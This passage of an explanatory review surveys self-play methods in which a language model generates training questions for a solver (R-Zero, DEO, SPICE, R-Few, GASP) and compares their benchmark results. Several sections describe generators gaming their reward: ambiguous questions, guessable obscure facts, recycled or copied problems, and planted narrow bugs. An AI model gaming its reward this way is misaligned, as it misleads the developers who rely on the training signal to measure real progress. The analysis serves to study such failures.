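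| Model | Before training | Without rewriting | R-Zero | DEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B | 23.4 | 27.5 | 25.9 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.6 | 45.7 | 45.9 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.1 | 51.8 | 52.9 | 53.6 |

DEO also took 52% to 61% less time than R-Zero. More surprisingly, the solver scored at most about one point higher with R-Zero's trained generator than it did without rewriting, even though R-Zero had larger pools of questions for the two Qwen models.

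These gaps are small given how few problems some of the benchmarks contain. Two of the seven are AIME contests with 30 problems each, so one extra correct answer on either raises the overall average by almost half a point. When Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote and rewrote the questions, the 4-billion-parameter solver's average rose from 47.6 to 49.6, but four more correct answers on AIME 2024 account for nearly all of that gain.

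DEO selects on the same kind of score as R-Zero, so an ambiguous question that splits the solver's answers is still likely to be selected. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that high uncertainty can mean a badly posed task. Freezing the generator prevents the problem from building up in its weights, because every round starts with fresh questions from the same model. But selection doesn't depend on earlier rounds, so it can favour the same questions again.

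Rewriting raised the share of questions in the target range of agreement from 51% to 69%. The 69% is probably too high, because it is calculated from the same answers that were used to decide which questions to keep. Some questions were kept only because the solver's answers happened to split the right way, and they would look less suitable if the solver answered them again.

The paper also proves that, under several strong assumptions, an idealised version of DEO that draws exactly from q makes the solver more certain of its answers, even on the least favourable mixes of questions within a certain distance of π₀. But the proof keeps the initial model's most common answers fixed, so it shows that the solver gives those answers more reliably, not that it learns to correct the wrong ones.

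### Keeping self-play shallow

In Go, longer self-play is desirable because it explores the consequences of the rules more fully. Wei and colleagues argue that in task generation, longer training could instead lead the generator to the strategies described earlier for holding a solve rate. They recommend keeping the generator close to the behaviour its instructions produce. It can still learn to pass the validity checks and roughly judge difficulty.

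They also recommend basing tasks on large and varied collections of real material, such as code repositories. They advise against using self-play to improve a model's ordinary language unless the model keeps training on current human language. One of their examples is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. The optimal response is to accept any positive amount, but people often reject offers they consider unfair. A model that learned only by playing itself could miss such expectations.

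Wei and colleagues trained all their versions for the same number of steps and always used real repositories, so they didn't measure the effect of these recommendations. A real repository provides realistic code and tests, but it doesn't stop a generator from planting only one narrow kind of bug or hiding a random failure in scrambled code.

It is also hard to know when to stop training the generator. In Lean, CompassPlay's generator was mostly renaming old theorems by iteration 39, while Bailey and colleagues' generator didn't start collapsing until at least round 75. Developers would have to watch for gaming in each system instead of relying on a fixed number of steps.

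### Questions drawn from documents

SPICE, developed mostly at Meta, draws its questions from 20,000 documents about mathematics and other subjects. The generator reads a passage and writes a question whose answer comes from it, and the solver answers without seeing the passage. The passage limits the subject of the question and supplies an answer that doesn't depend on the solver's majority vote.

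If v is the variance of the solver's results over eight attempts, the generator earns

exp(−(v − 0.25)² / 0.02)

for a valid question and −0.1 for a badly formatted one. The reward is highest at a solve rate of one half.

A 4-billion-parameter solver averaged 43.9% with documents and 40.7% without them. Removing the documents takes away both the outside subject matter and the outside answers, so this test doesn't show which mattered more. Training the generator also helped. The solver averaged 43.0% when a frozen 32-billion-parameter model wrote the questions, compared with 44.9% in SPICE's main results. The trained generator also did better with the three other models tested.

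The choice of reward still mattered when the generator worked from documents. Solvers averaged 50.6% in mathematics and 35.0% in general reasoning under SPICE's reward, compared with 48.2% and 30.8% under Absolute Zero's.

A generator tied to documents can still write questions that are hard for no useful reason. A passage might mention how many people attended a town meeting in 1923. If the generator turns this into a question with four choices, a solver that guesses at random will be right a quarter of the time, and the generator's average reward will be 0.68. If two of the choices are obviously wrong, the average will be 0.91. The question would pass a check against the document because it has a correct answer, but the solver couldn't find that answer by reasoning. The solver could memorise it, but the generator could then move on to another obscure fact.

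SPICE prompts the generator to write questions that the solver can work out without the document, which should discourage this, but the reward doesn't enforce that instruction. Training only on multiple-choice questions gave a lower average than training only on open questions (42.0% against 43.7%). But the multiple-choice solver was better at general reasoning and worse at mathematics, so guessing isn't the obvious explanation.

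A question can also look harder than it is, as one printed example shows. The passage gives the sizes of the Sun and Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the generator wrote a question about the Moon's diameter. Later it wrote one about an alien planet whose moon and star have the same diameters as ours and produce perfect eclipses. The solver had to find the distance to the star. Ratios give the answer, but a solver that recognises the numbers can skip the geometry, because the correct choice is 149,600,000 km, the well-known distance from the Earth to the Sun.

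### Human examples and hard goal problems

Each prompt for R-Few's generator includes between zero and five human-written problems, drawn from a sample of a 232,000-problem collection. Yu and colleagues used samples of 1% (about 2,300 problems) and 5% (about 11,600). An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 53.7 over nine benchmarks with R-Zero, 55.1 with R-Few using the 1% sample, and 56.7 with R-Few using the 5% sample. The solver also trained on the human problems, with extra weight, so these gains don't show how much the examples in the generator's prompt contributed.

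The examples did seem to keep the questions from becoming too long. R-Few's question length and variety stayed stable. With R-Zero, a measure of variety based on neighbouring word pairs fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps, then rose again as the questions became extremely long. Longer questions contain more distinct word pairs, so the increase didn't mean that the questions had become more varied.

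R-Few still rewards the generator when half of the solver's answers agree and uses majority answers as labels. An ambiguous question can therefore earn the full reward even if its style and length resemble those of a human-written problem. The paper describes a term that measures how close a question is to the human examples, but neither its reward formula nor its algorithm includes that term. If the term were included, the generator could earn the extra reward by copying the examples. SOAR's early generators copied examples even without such an incentive.

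*GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) takes as its goals real coding problems that a model can't solve after ordinary reinforcement learning. For each problem, the generator writes an easier variant, then a harder version of that variant, so that the tasks gradually approach the goal. This constrains the direction of the curriculum as well as its subject.

GASP improved results on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, by 2.5% over self-play without goals. A problem counts as solved if any of 20 attempts succeeds, so the result measures how many problems the model can solve at all, not how reliably it solves them. GASP also solved some of the goal problems that every baseline failed.

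But putting a goal in the prompt doesn't guarantee a useful task. Bailey and colleagues' generator was also given an unsolved target each time, and without the Guide it still learned to write needlessly complicated theorems. GASP's generator could write variants that share a goal's story or wording but not the idea that makes the goal hard.

### Restricting the generator's vocabulary

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, try to keep an R-Zero-style generator's questions varied without giving it outside material. They mask part of the generator's vocabulary so that it can't keep relying on the same words. However, the generator can still ask an old question in new words, and its questions can still be ambiguous or have incorrect majority answers.

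### What AI developers have reported

Meta's researchers trained task generators with reward in two research experiments, SPICE and the bug-planting system. SPICE started from small open models, and the bug-planting system started from an early version of Meta's Code World Model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Neither paper reports using the method to train Meta's main models.

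According to Bailey and colleagues, Google DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof used a fixed Gemini model to write problems related to the hard one it was working on. DeepSeek's V3.2 report describes an agent that writes tasks for a main model but mentions no reward for the agent. These cases don't show whether any developer trains a generator with reward for its main models, because a company could do so without publishing it.
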